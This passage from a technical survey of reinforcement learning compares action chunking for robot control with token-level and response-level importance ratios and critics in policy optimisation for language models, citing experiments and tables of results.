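With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the recorded behaviour must lose more than 0.3 of reward over each stretch of h steps. Chunks therefore suit data from a clumsy robot that did not react to events, and n-step backups suit data from a skilled operator who did. The condition compares the chunking policy's true value with the n-step critic's estimate. The n-step policy may do better than that estimate, so the condition does not fully compare the two policies.

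Reactions matter when the environment is random. If the outcome of each command is certain, a replayed chunk always leads to the same states and ε is zero. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an unexpected outcome, weak consistency is guaranteed with an ε of 0.12 for chunks of five and 0.64 for chunks of 25. Simulated physics is mostly predictable, so tests in simulation may make chunked critics look better than they would on real robots.

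Chunks also have the usual drawback of open-loop execution, which *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes as part of a trade-off. Chunked critics carry value across many time steps with less accumulated error, but single-step critics can join the good parts of different recordings at any state. The method combines the two by using a chunked critic to guide a single-step one.

### A long chunk for the critic, a short one for the policy

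In the peg example, the robot can avoid the trap if it executes only the first command of its chosen chunk and then looks again. It pushes, then presses if the peg has lined up and backs off if it has not. This earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 on average, the best possible result, even though the critic's value for "push, press" is wrong.

Li, Park and Levine prove that this kind of execution is close to optimal when recorded behaviour is predictable enough. Roughly, this means that within each source of data, the first command must largely determine how good the outcome will be h steps later. But a policy that must produce a full chunk of 25 commands is hard to train, even if the robot discards most of them.

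*Decoupled Q-chunking* therefore trains the policy to output only the beginning of a chunk. The main critic still values chunks of, say, 25 commands. A second critic values just the first one or five commands, and learns from the main critic how well they can turn out if the rest of the chunk is good. It does so with a lopsided loss. If c is the main critic's value for a recorded chunk minus the second critic's value for its beginning, the loss is

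κc² if c is positive, and (1 − κ)c² if c is negative.

With κ = 0.5, the second critic learns the average over the recorded continuations. A higher κ penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If half of the continuations are worth 1 and half are worth 0, a κ of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.5. To act, the program draws 32 short chunks from an imitation policy, executes the one to which the second critic assigns the highest value, and then takes a new observation.

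The researchers tested the method on six of the hardest OGBench environments, training entirely offline on up to a billion recorded steps, with ten runs per setting. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the best chunk lengths and other settings for each method in each environment.

| Environment | One-step | n-step | Q-chunking | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 98 |
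| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 92 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 92 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 93 | 20 | 96 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 19 | 91 | 28 | 83 |

These results are stronger evidence about credit assignment than the earlier cube experiments, because no method could explore. The one-step and n-step methods both choose a single action at a time. In the maze, where episodes last up to 4,000 steps, success rose from 0 to 95 per cent when the critic's backups spanned 25 steps instead of one. Faster backups were therefore decisive on tasks this long, although they had made little difference offline on shorter ones.

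The decoupled method, which removes the n-step bias, did far better than n-step backups with four and eight cubes, but slightly worse in the maze and clearly worse on the larger puzzle. A hybrid that applied 25-step backups directly to a critic for chunks of five actions, with no second critic, scored 95 per cent on that puzzle.

When an ordinary Q-chunking policy executed only the beginning of its output, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time in the maze but 40 per cent or less everywhere else, so observing more often was not enough by itself. The best number of commands to choose at once also differed between robots. With a 25-step critic, the humanoid succeeded 92 per cent of the time when it chose single commands and 51 per cent when it chose five. With four cubes, the arm succeeded 45 per cent of the time with single commands and 92 per cent with five. A humanoid that has to keep its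 balance probably gains more from frequent corrections than an arm does. For the arm, five commands may be easier for the second critic to evaluate than one, as Korniak and colleagues' explanation would suggest.

SEAR's results also suggest that a chunked critic may not be sufficient. Success fell when a single-step policy supplied the actions for the chunked critic's targets.

*Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) presents another way to train a policy that can react. It uses PPO on data collected by the current policy, with an ordinary critic that estimates only the values of states, so it avoids the difficulty of learning values for whole chunks. The policy plans a sequence of commands at the start of each chunk, then adds Gaussian noise to each command during execution. The update uses one advantage and one importance ratio for the whole chunk.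 For tasks that require quick reactions, a second component adjusts each planned command to the current state.

### Chunk lengths that change with the state

The best chunk length can vary even within one task. A robot walking down a straight corridor can commit to many steps, but at a corner it needs to look more often. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic to choose how many commands to execute from a chunk generated by the policy, which contains up to ten commands in most environments. The critic estimates the return from executing only the first command before deciding again, from executing the first two, and so on up to the full chunk. The options are all taken from the start of the same chunk, so their values differ only because of how long the robot commits.

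The critic is a *causal Transformer*, a network in which each output depends only on the current and earlier parts of the input sequence, so it can estimate the value of every length in one pass. During training, the program picks lengths at random, with higher-valued lengths more likely to be picked. At test time, it picks the length with the highest value.

Shin and colleagues compared the method with Q-chunking and several single-action methods on 30 OGBench tasks, with a million offline steps and then a million online steps. The table shows final success rates in per cent.

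| Environment | Best single-action method | Fixed chunks | Adaptive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 24 | 57 | 67 |
| Four cubes | 10 | 33 | 52 |
| Puzzle with 16 buttons | 64 | 38 | 90 |
| Four-legged robot playing soccer | 74 | 67 | 84 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 99 | 47 | 72 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 92 | 32 | 82 |

Fixed chunks did worse than the best single-action method in four of the six environments, including all three with walking robots. Adaptive lengths recovered much of that loss, but single actions remained ahead in both mazes. In a further test, the program kept the same critic but chose lengths at random, and performance fell in every environment tested. This shows that the choice of length made the difference, which the table alone could not show because the adaptive method also has a different critic from Q-chunking.

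The approach also worked with GR00T N1.7, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. Shin and colleagues left this model unchanged and trained only small policy and value networks on top of it. In simulation, adaptive chunk lengths raised the success rate from 59.4 to 71.0 per cent on one robot and from 44.5 to 71.9 per cent on another. Q-chunking with a fixed length of eight performed about as well as the original model.

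The bias from recorded reactions remains when the program chooses the length by value. In the peg example, the critic would value "push" followed by a new decision at 0.64 and "push, press" at 1, so the program would choose the longer chunk and earn 0.1. Shin and colleagues' analysis of how the values compare assumes an environment without randomness, which excludes this case. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also picks a length in each state, extends open-loop consistency to several candidate lengths at once. Under its assumptions about the data and the critic, it proves that adaptive lengths beat any fixed length.

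## Tokens or whole responses as the unit of the update

Action chunking changes what a policy chooses at each decision. Language models usually still choose one token at a time, and researchers change only the unit of credit. Much of the debate is about whether each token should have its own importance ratio or the whole response should share one. This choice matters once a program uses one batch of responses for several updates. It does not arise in plain REINFORCE, as the first section showed.

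### How GRPO works

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, resembles PPO but has no critic. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, omitting the critic saves the memory a second large network would need. It also avoids training a language model to predict values, a task with no established best practice.

GRPO instead compares several responses to the same prompt. The model writes a group of them, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each response i a reward rᵢ. The advantage is the reward relative to the group,

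Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

and every token in the response gets this same advantage. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58.

The program next splits a large batch of responses into mini-batches and makes one update with each. As in PPO, each token t gets its own importance ratio

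wₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

where π(yₜ) is short for the probability of token t given the prompt and all earlier tokens. For a response y with |y| tokens, GRPO maximises

(1/|y|) Σₜ min( wₜA, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

averaged over the responses.

Clipping by token has two weaknesses. In a good response, a token stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes 1 + ε. Lambert notes that this can exclude rare but important tokens, such as those in a key step of an argument. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3, which is already past the limit of 1.2. In a bad response, a token that has become more likely has no cap on its ratio, so a single token can dominate the update. CISPO addresses both problems by capping the ratio while keeping every token's gradient.

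### One ratio for the whole response

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, published in July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reports that GRPO can make large models collapse during training, often irreversibly. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the clipping range did not help.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" attributes GRPO's unstable training to its token-level importance ratios. Importance sampling corrects an average over many samples, but GRPO draws only one token from each next-token distribution. The paper argues that the resulting noise builds up over long responses and that clipping makes it worse. It holds that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward, so the ratio and the clipping should apply to the whole response, which is what the checker scores.

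The team's method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but uses the ratio

s = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/|y|)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent, a few tokens could cause large swings in the ratio, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. If s leaves the range in the direction that the advantage favours, GSPO drops the entire response from the update.

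Leaving out clipping, the two methods' gradients for one response are

GRPO: A · (1/|y|) · Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

GSPO: A · s · (1/|y|) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

The gradients of GRPO and GSPO differ only in how they weight tokens. GRPO weights each token by its own importance ratio, while GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same weight.

The argument from single samples is weaker than it looks, because an importance-weighted average is unbiased for any number of samples, and more samples only reduce its noise. GSPO also has just one sample of each response it weights. A better objection, from the first section, is that token ratios do not correct for the text before each token. But GSPO does not make that correction either, because its exponent 1/|y| changes the true response ratio.

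"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" also describes a variant, GSPO-token, that allows a different advantage for each token, for example in tasks with several turns. If all tokens in a response have the same advantage, GSPO-token gives the same update as GSPO.

### Why routing disturbs token ratios

The Qwen team compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router in each layer sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The team updated the model four times per batch. The clipping range was 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO and 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO.

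GSPO reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores than GRPO with the same computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The team concludes that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and make poor use of the data. However, GSPO's narrow clipping range also keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the responses, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of changing the ratio.

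Routing causes an additional problem for GRPO. After a single update, the 48-layer model replaced about 10 per cent of the experts it activated for the same response. A token's probability can therefore jump because the token passes through different experts, even if the update changed each expert only slightly. Many of these jumps cancel in an average over the response, so they affect s much less than they affect wₜ.

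GRPO needed *routing replay* to train this model properly. This method records which experts the old policy used for each token and makes the current policy use the same ones when computing the ratios. It takes extra memory and communication, and it restricts which experts the model can use. GSPO trained stably without it, and the team then used GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

### The token objective as an approximation

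The same team called GRPO's objective ill-posed in its July paper but revised its view of token ratios in December 2025. Its December paper, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, derives the conditions under which a token-level objective is a good substitute for the response-level one.

Write each token ratio as 1 + δₜ. The true response ratio is their product:

π(y) / π_old(y) = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + products of two or more δs

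If the δs are small enough, the products are negligible. What remains is a sum over tokens, and its gradient, multiplied by the reward R, is

R · Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

This is REINFORCE with a ratio for each token, so a mismatch between the unit of reward and the unit of the ratio is harmless as long as the approximation holds. GRPO also divides by the response length, which the derivation does not justify.

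The table shows how good the approximation is when every token has the same ratio.

| Tokens | Ratio of each token | True response ratio | First-order estimate | GSPO ratio | Within GSPO's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.72 | 2.00 | 1.001 | no |
| 1,000 | 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 1.0001 | yes |
| 10,000 | 1.0001 | 2.72 | 2.00 | 1.0001 | yes |

In the first row, the approximation is poor, and GSPO drops the response if its advantage is positive. GRPO keeps all the tokens because each token's ratio is far inside GRPO's range. In the second row, the estimate is nearly exact and both methods keep the response. The third row has the same total drift as the first, but GSPO keeps the response because its ratio depends only on the average drift per token, which is lower here. At the upper end of GSPO's range, a 1,000-token response has become about 1.5 times as likely and a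 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

GSPO also appears to work mainly as a filter. In the first row, a full correction would multiply the response's gradient by 2.72. GRPO and GSPO both multiply it by 1.001 before clipping, so without clipping their updates would be almost the same. They differ mainly in which tokens or responses they drop.

Real token ratios move in both directions, so their changes can cancel in a response-level ratio and hide drift. Suppose 500 tokens have become 5.1 per cent more likely and 500 others 4.9 per cent less likely, so that the changes cancel exactly. The true response ratio and the GSPO ratio are then both 1, although every token probability has changed by about 5 per cent. The first-order estimate is 2.25, so it can be wrong even when the whole response is no more likely than before.

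### Two sources of drift

The approximation requires the policy in training to be close to the one that generated the responses. These can differ for two reasons, which the December paper separates by splitting each token's ratio into two factors:

π(yₜ) / μ_old(yₜ) = [ π_old(yₜ) / μ_old(yₜ) ] · [ π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ) ]

Here μ_old is the old policy as computed by the *inference engine*, the software that generates text, and π_old is the same policy as computed by the training software. The two programs use different numerical methods, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. The first factor measures this discrepancy, and the second measures *staleness*, the change in the policy since it generated the responses. The approximation is good only if both factors are close to 1. Routing can move both away from 1, because the two programs may select different experts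 and each update may change the selection.

The researchers tested this with MiniRL, a simple method that adds a ratio and a clipping decision for each token to REINFORCE and uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 maths problems, with 1,024 responses per update. To make the discrepancy large, they generated text at lower numerical precision than they used in training. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

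With one update per batch, no responses are stale, so the ratio corrects only for the difference between the two programs. MiniRL was most stable and scored highest in this setting. Without the ratio, training soon collapsed. Dividing by response length, which biases the objective, left training stable but lowered the scores.

With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and routing replay. In the runs with two and four updates, leaving out either one made training collapse early. The best form of replay depended on the number of updates. With two, replaying the experts that the training software had chosen for the old policy worked better, and this leaves the policy unaltered in the first mini-batch. With four or eight, replaying the experts that the inference engine had chosen worked better. This reduces both kinds of drift but alters the policy from the start.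 Once training was stable, runs with one update per batch and runs with several reached similar peak scores.

These results show that training a large mixture-of-experts model with token ratios can be stable if the program controls both kinds of drift. The experiments did not include GSPO, so they do not show that token ratios are better than GSPO's whole-response ratios.

*Truncated importance sampling*, a common safeguard against the discrepancy between the two programs, caps the ratio at a constant. Lambert notes that it has no lower limit, unlike PPO's clipping. The December experiments used a cap of 5.

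### What each ratio corrects

*Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains three ways an update based on old responses can be wrong. For any given token, the old policy sampled that token. It generated the text before the token, which the current policy might not have generated. It also generated the text after the token, so the reward reflects how the old policy would finish the response.

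The table compares four ratios for token t in a response of T tokens.

| Ratio | Formula | Corrects for | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | wₜ | the token | low |
| Cumulative | w₁w₂…wₜ | the token and the text before it | grows with t |
| Full response | w₁w₂…w_T | the token and the text before and after it | highest |
| GSPO | (w₁w₂…w_T)^(1/T) | none of them exactly | low |

Only the full response ratio is free of bias when the reward arrives at the end. Li and Liu (2025) prove this in one line by noting that multiplying a response's probability under the old policy by the ratio gives its probability under the current one. The ratio's drawback is high variance. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance v, the full ratio for a response of T tokens has variance (1 + v)ᵀ − 1. With v = 0.001, this is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000.

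The bias of token ratios grows with the total drift. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the gap between the true objective and the token-level one by

2 · A_max · (Σₜ εₜ)²

where A_max is the largest possible advantage. εₜ is the largest possible difference between the two policies at position t, measured as the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. If εₜ is 0.001 at each of 1,000 positions, the bound is 2A_max, which guarantees nothing. If it is 0.0001, the bound is 0.02A_max.

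Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, measured the bias directly. They made 31 consecutive updates to a 4-billion-parameter model using one batch of responses. During these updates, they compared the gradient from the old responses with one from fresh responses by the updated model. After eight or more updates in one run, the squared bias of the token-ratio gradient was 15 to 27 times the level that noise alone would produce. A gradient with no ratio had almost no measurable bias.

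In a second run, which used GRPO's own updates, the results depended on how far the policy had drifted. After four to eight updates, when the drift was moderate, the token-ratio gradient had the smaller total error because it was less noisy. After 16 or more, when the drift was large, the gradient without ratios had the smaller error.

Xie and colleagues' method, RFPO, drops the ratio but ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. When they increased the number of updates per batch from 1 to 32, GRPO's accuracy on a coding benchmark fell from 67 to 24 per cent, while RFPO's stayed at about 67. RFPO clips token by token, so a method can be stable without a response-level unit. Besides dropping the ratio, RFPO also differs from GRPO in limiting the absolute change in probability.

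### Cumulative ratios

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose the cumulative ratio as a compromise. For the token at position t, it leaves out the ratios of all later tokens. Those ratios average to 1 under the old policy, so multiplying by them adds noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that leaving them out adds no bias, provided each token's advantage depends only on the text up to and including that token.

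In practice, CTPO uses GRPO's advantage, which depends on the finished response, so the proof does not apply. In the three-token example from the first section, each token of the rewarded answer had a ratio of 1.1 and the whole answer had a ratio of 1.331, so a correct update multiplies all three tokens' gradients by 1.331. The cumulative ratios are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331, so only the last token gets the right weight. The first token's ratio does not account for the current policy also being more likely to complete the answer correctly. An exact critic for the current policy would account for this.

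Cumulative ratios also need a clipping range that widens with the token's position, t. If the token ratios vary independently, the spread of the logarithm of their product grows with the square root of t, and measurements during training matched this closely. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, CTPO clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20 per cent of late ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a range from e^(−0.025√t) to e^(0.05√t), which is 0.98 to 1.05 for the first token and 0.61 to 2.72 for token 400. The share of clipped tokens then stayed at about 5 to 10 per cent throughout the response.

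CTPO was tested on competition maths problems, where the model could write and run Python code. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 43.2 per cent for GRPO, 47.7 for GSPO and 51.4 for CTPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.6, 55.5 and 58.8. But with a fixed clipping range, CTPO reached only 55.7 per cent on the larger model, so nearly all of its advantage over GSPO there depended on its clipping rule.

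### Mixing the two ratios

Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, combine GRPO's and GSPO's ratios into a weighted average,

λwₜ + (1 − λ)s

One version of DHPO sets λ to 0.5. The other gives more weight to the token ratio where the model is uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its prediction. Both versions clip the two ratios separately before mixing them.

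The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters. GMPO, another method in the comparison, takes the geometric mean of token ratios to reduce the influence of outliers.

| Method | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| GSPO | 39.3 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| GMPO | 42.3 | 53.7 | 58.7 |
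| CISPO | 43.8 | 54.7 | 52.4 |
| DHPO, equal weights | 42.6 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| DHPO, weights from entropy | 44.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |

The better hybrid beat GRPO and GSPO by two to five points on every model, but it beat the best of the other methods by only 0.5 to 1 point. GSPO scored within a point of GRPO on every model, a much smaller difference than the Qwen team's results suggest.

The response-level ratio also does less in the hybrid than the formula implies. Min and colleagues clip both ratios to the range 0.8 to 1.28, which is hundreds of times as wide as the range the Qwen team used for GSPO. The response-level ratio is an average over the whole response, so it will rarely leave such a wide range, and clipping it removes almost nothing from the update. The ratio mostly pulls each token's weight toward 1. The gains may therefore come more from weakening the token ratios than from any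 response-level correction.

### Dropping whole responses

The ratio and the clipping can use different units. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for clipping by response even when the ratios are computed per token. Ignoring one token in the loss does not change the policies, so all later tokens still follow text that the current policy might not have written. The proposed remedy is to exclude the whole response if the policies differ too much at any token.

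FlashREINFORCE also uses token ratios but accepts or rejects whole responses. It measures how far the probability of each sampled token has moved, averages this over the response, and drops the response if the average exceeds a threshold. When trained on responses generated several updates earlier, a version that dropped individual tokens collapsed after about 1,200 updates. A version that dropped nothing stopped improving after about 4,000, while the full method kept improving. This comparison changes the unit of clipping but keeps the token ratios, unlike the comparison between GRPO and GSPO.

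A narrow range for GSPO's ratio does not work in every setting. In earlier experiments, Hu and colleagues limited the geometric mean of the token ratios to between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99 per cent of the data, and training collapsed, although the Qwen team's range was even narrower. A suitable range probably depends on how old the responses are and how much the inference engine and the training software disagree.

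A token-level rule can also take the rest of the response into account. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change early in a response affects all the text that follows, so it adds more error than a change near the end. Its method, CPPO, gives each token a limit that depends on its position and a budget for the total drift up to that point.

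### Models without token probabilities

All of these ratios require a model that writes from left to right, so that each token has a probability that depends only on the text before it. A *diffusion language model* instead starts with a response made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in varying order. For such a model, the token ratio in GRPO either is undefined or takes a lot of computation.

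Early methods used substitutes for token log-probabilities. One method, d1, used each token's probability given only the prompt, which ignores the rest of the response. Others used the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO), an estimate that is never higher on average than the logarithm of the response's true probability. To compute it, the program blanks out a random fraction of the tokens, adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the missing ones, and divides by that fraction. It then averages the results over many random choices. The ELBO methods split this estimate into one part per token. These parts are not the log-probabilities of single tokens, and only their total is a bound on the response's log-probability.

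Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one action. Their method, ESPO, uses the ratio

exp( (L − L_old) / |y| )

where L and L_old are the ELBOs of the response under the current and old policies. The division by length comes from GSPO. Without it, the ratios became so extreme that the method was unusable.

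Ou and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles, varying the unit and the estimate of the response's probability separately. With d1's estimate, the model failed to learn with either tokens or whole responses as the unit. With the ELBO and token-level ratios, it learned at first but then collapsed. With the ELBO and response-level ratios, it learned quickly and stably and reached the highest reward.

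The gains were largest on puzzles. The table shows accuracy for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three response lengths. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. wd1 is another earlier training method.

| Task | Before training | d1 | wd1 | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
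| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 37.0 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |

Ou and colleagues attribute the large gains on puzzles to the need for every part of a solution to fit with the others. On maths, they think the model's existing knowledge limits what training can add. ESPO also led on a second diffusion model, Dream, scoring 66.8 per cent on Countdown against 36.3 for the best earlier method, and 71.8 per cent on Sudoku against 61.7.

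The ELBO is itself a noisy estimate, since the program can try only a few random sets of blanks. ESPO uses two sets per response, and the same sets for the current and old policies so that part of the noise cancels. Using four sets instead of one would raise the total computation by only about 47 per cent, because much of the computation goes into generating the responses.

A third possible unit, between the token and the response, is a single step of filling in blanks. LLaDOU treats each such step as an action and computes its probability from the partly finished response. This matches how the model generates text, but the program has to store all the intermediate states and run the model again for each one. Ou and colleagues consider this impractical for large models because the computing resources needed for an update grow with the number of steps.

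## Critics that value tokens, spans or whole answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while PPO's critic estimates the expected reward after each token, so the advantage can differ from token to token. Other methods estimate one value per span of tokens or per reasoning step.

### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually computes token advantages by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). For an answer with a single reward R at the end and no discounting, the formula is

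Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is a temporal-difference error, which here is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. For the last token, it is R minus the estimate just before that token. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, a token's advantage is only the change that the token itself causes. With λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave

Âₜ = R − V(sₜ)

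In the three-token example from the first section, only the answer 111 earns a reward. With an exact critic, the tokens of 110 get advantages of 1/8, 1/4 and −1/2 if λ = 0, but −1/8, −1/4 and −1/2 if λ = 1. Only λ = 0 gives the two correct tokens positive credit. Both settings produce the right update on average, but λ = 1 is noisier. However, a poor critic does less harm when λ = 1, because V(sₜ) then serves only as a baseline and its errors add noise but no bias. With a lower λ, the advantage also depends on the critic's later estimates, and their errors bias the update.

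A critic has to be very accurate to value single tokens in a long answer. With an exact critic and λ = 0, the average squared advantages of all the tokens add up to the variance of the reward. In the example they are 1/64, 1/32 and 1/16, and their sum, 7/64, is the variance of a reward that comes one time in eight. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 1/4, so the typical (root-mean-square) advantage of a token is at most 0.016 in a 1,000-token answer and 0.005 in a 10,000-token answer. Critic errors of 0.05 that vary from token to token would hide advantages this small. If the critic values 20 spans instead, the typical advantage of a span can be as large as 0.11.

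*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical answer lengths at about 500 tokens for school maths and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

### How token critics fail on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on competition maths with standard PPO, and its answers became much shorter and its scores fell. One of the two causes they found is that designers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's estimate then rises as the answer grows, whether or not the reasoning is good. Early tokens have most of this rise ahead of them, so they get the largest advantages, and the policy learns to write less.

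The second cause is the usual setting of λ = 0.95, which also determines the critic's training targets. In the target for a token k places before the end, the reward has a weight of about 0.95ᵏ, which is 0.6 per cent for k = 100. For tokens further back, the critic learns almost entirely from its own estimates. Yuan and colleagues therefore train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts, and use λ = 1 for the critic but a lower λ for the policy. These changes raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0.

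In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another failure, which they call the tail effect. They plotted a critic's estimates along correct and incorrect answers to ten randomly chosen maths problems. The curves overlapped until close to the end, where the critic could apparently distinguish them. They used λ = 1, so a token in a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − V(sₜ), which stays roughly constant until the estimate rises near the end, and then vanishes. Credit therefore depends on a token's position in the answer, not on what it contributed.

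The plots show only the critic's estimates, which are not enough to determine how much of this pattern is error. If the outcome is undecided until late, an exact critic's curves would overlap too, and it would correctly give no credit once the outcome is settled. Also, with λ = 1, a critic whose estimates stay flat until the end gives most tokens nearly the same advantage as a single value for the whole prompt would. The tail effect alone is therefore a weak explanation for PPO's poor results.

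Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence against token critics in *VinePPO*. They estimated the true value at each step of a solution by having a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 continuations from that step and calculating the fraction that were correct. At best, about 65 per cent of the PPO critic's estimates came within 0.05 of this fraction, and the errors grew as the reasoning went on. For most of the training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

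The same critics looked well trained by the standard measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. A critic can probably score well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot rank the steps within a solution. *TPPO* (2026) gives examples in which a PPO critic's estimate rose where the true value fell, or the reverse.

### From one token to the whole answer

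*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested units of credit ranging from one token to the whole answer, while the model still sampled one token at a time. The setting was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. The method, MA-PPO, divides a finished answer into spans and treats each span as a macro-action. Each span gets one value from the critic, one advantage and one importance ratio, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. PPO's clipped objective applies to spans instead of tokens.

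The experiments tested several rules for ending a span. The simplest ends it after a fixed number of tokens, and a variant draws that number at random from 2, 3, 5 and 10. A parsing rule splits the answer into grammatical phrases of at most five tokens. The last rule ends a span when the next token would raise the *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text.

The table compares ordinary PPO with MA-PPO on Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and on their coding versions. The first three rows show the reward model's scores, and the last shows the percentage of programming problems solved in one attempt.

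| Task | 2 billion, PPO | 2 billion, MA-PPO | 7 billion, PPO | 7 billion, MA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.84 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Dialogue | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Question answering | −0.62 | −0.60 | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Code | 4.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

MA-PPO also learned faster. On summaries, the smaller model needed 1,700 updates with MA-PPO to reach the score it reached after 3,700 with PPO. Chai and colleagues reported an overall speed-up of 1.7 to 2 times.

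The judges' comparisons are weaker evidence, because each used only 50 pairs of answers. Human judges preferred MA-PPO's summaries in 74 per cent of pairs for the smaller model and 69 per cent for the larger. In dialogue the figures were 52 and 56 per cent, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 favoured MA-PPO's summaries even more often, but it agreed with the human judges on only 58 and 64 per cent of pairs. Two judges with these overall preferences would agree about as often if they chose independently.

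In the test of span length, spans of 3, 5 and 10 tokens and the whole answer all scored higher than single tokens. The best length depended on the task and the measure. Treating the whole answer as one action gave the highest reward-model score for summaries, while 10-token spans gave the highest score for dialogue. But when GPT-4 rated the summaries, 5-token spans gave the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency. The length that raises the reward-model score most during training may therefore not produce the best text.

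Spans helped even when they were not meaningful units of text. In summarization, spans of fixed or random length earned higher reward-model scores than spans based on grammar or perplexity, although the perplexity-based spans produced the most fluent text.

Chai and colleagues attribute the faster learning to having fewer actions. They argue that spans of n tokens leave only 1/n as many actions, so the policy gradient has fewer noisy terms. But in plain REINFORCE, the gradient is the same however the tokens are grouped, as the first section showed. Repeating an action in a game removes random choices, whereas a model whose tokens are grouped into spans still samples every token.

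The benefit must therefore come from the critic, GAE and clipping, which are the parts of PPO that do depend on the unit. GAE multiplies by λ once per span. If λ is 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away keeps 0.6 per cent of its weight with single tokens but 36 per cent with spans of five. Clipping becomes stricter because a span's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. The experiment does not separate these effects.

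This early result came from tasks that mostly have short answers, and Chai and colleagues left step-by-step reasoning to later research. Most researchers who then tested spans on mathematics also replaced the critic.

### Values from fresh continuations

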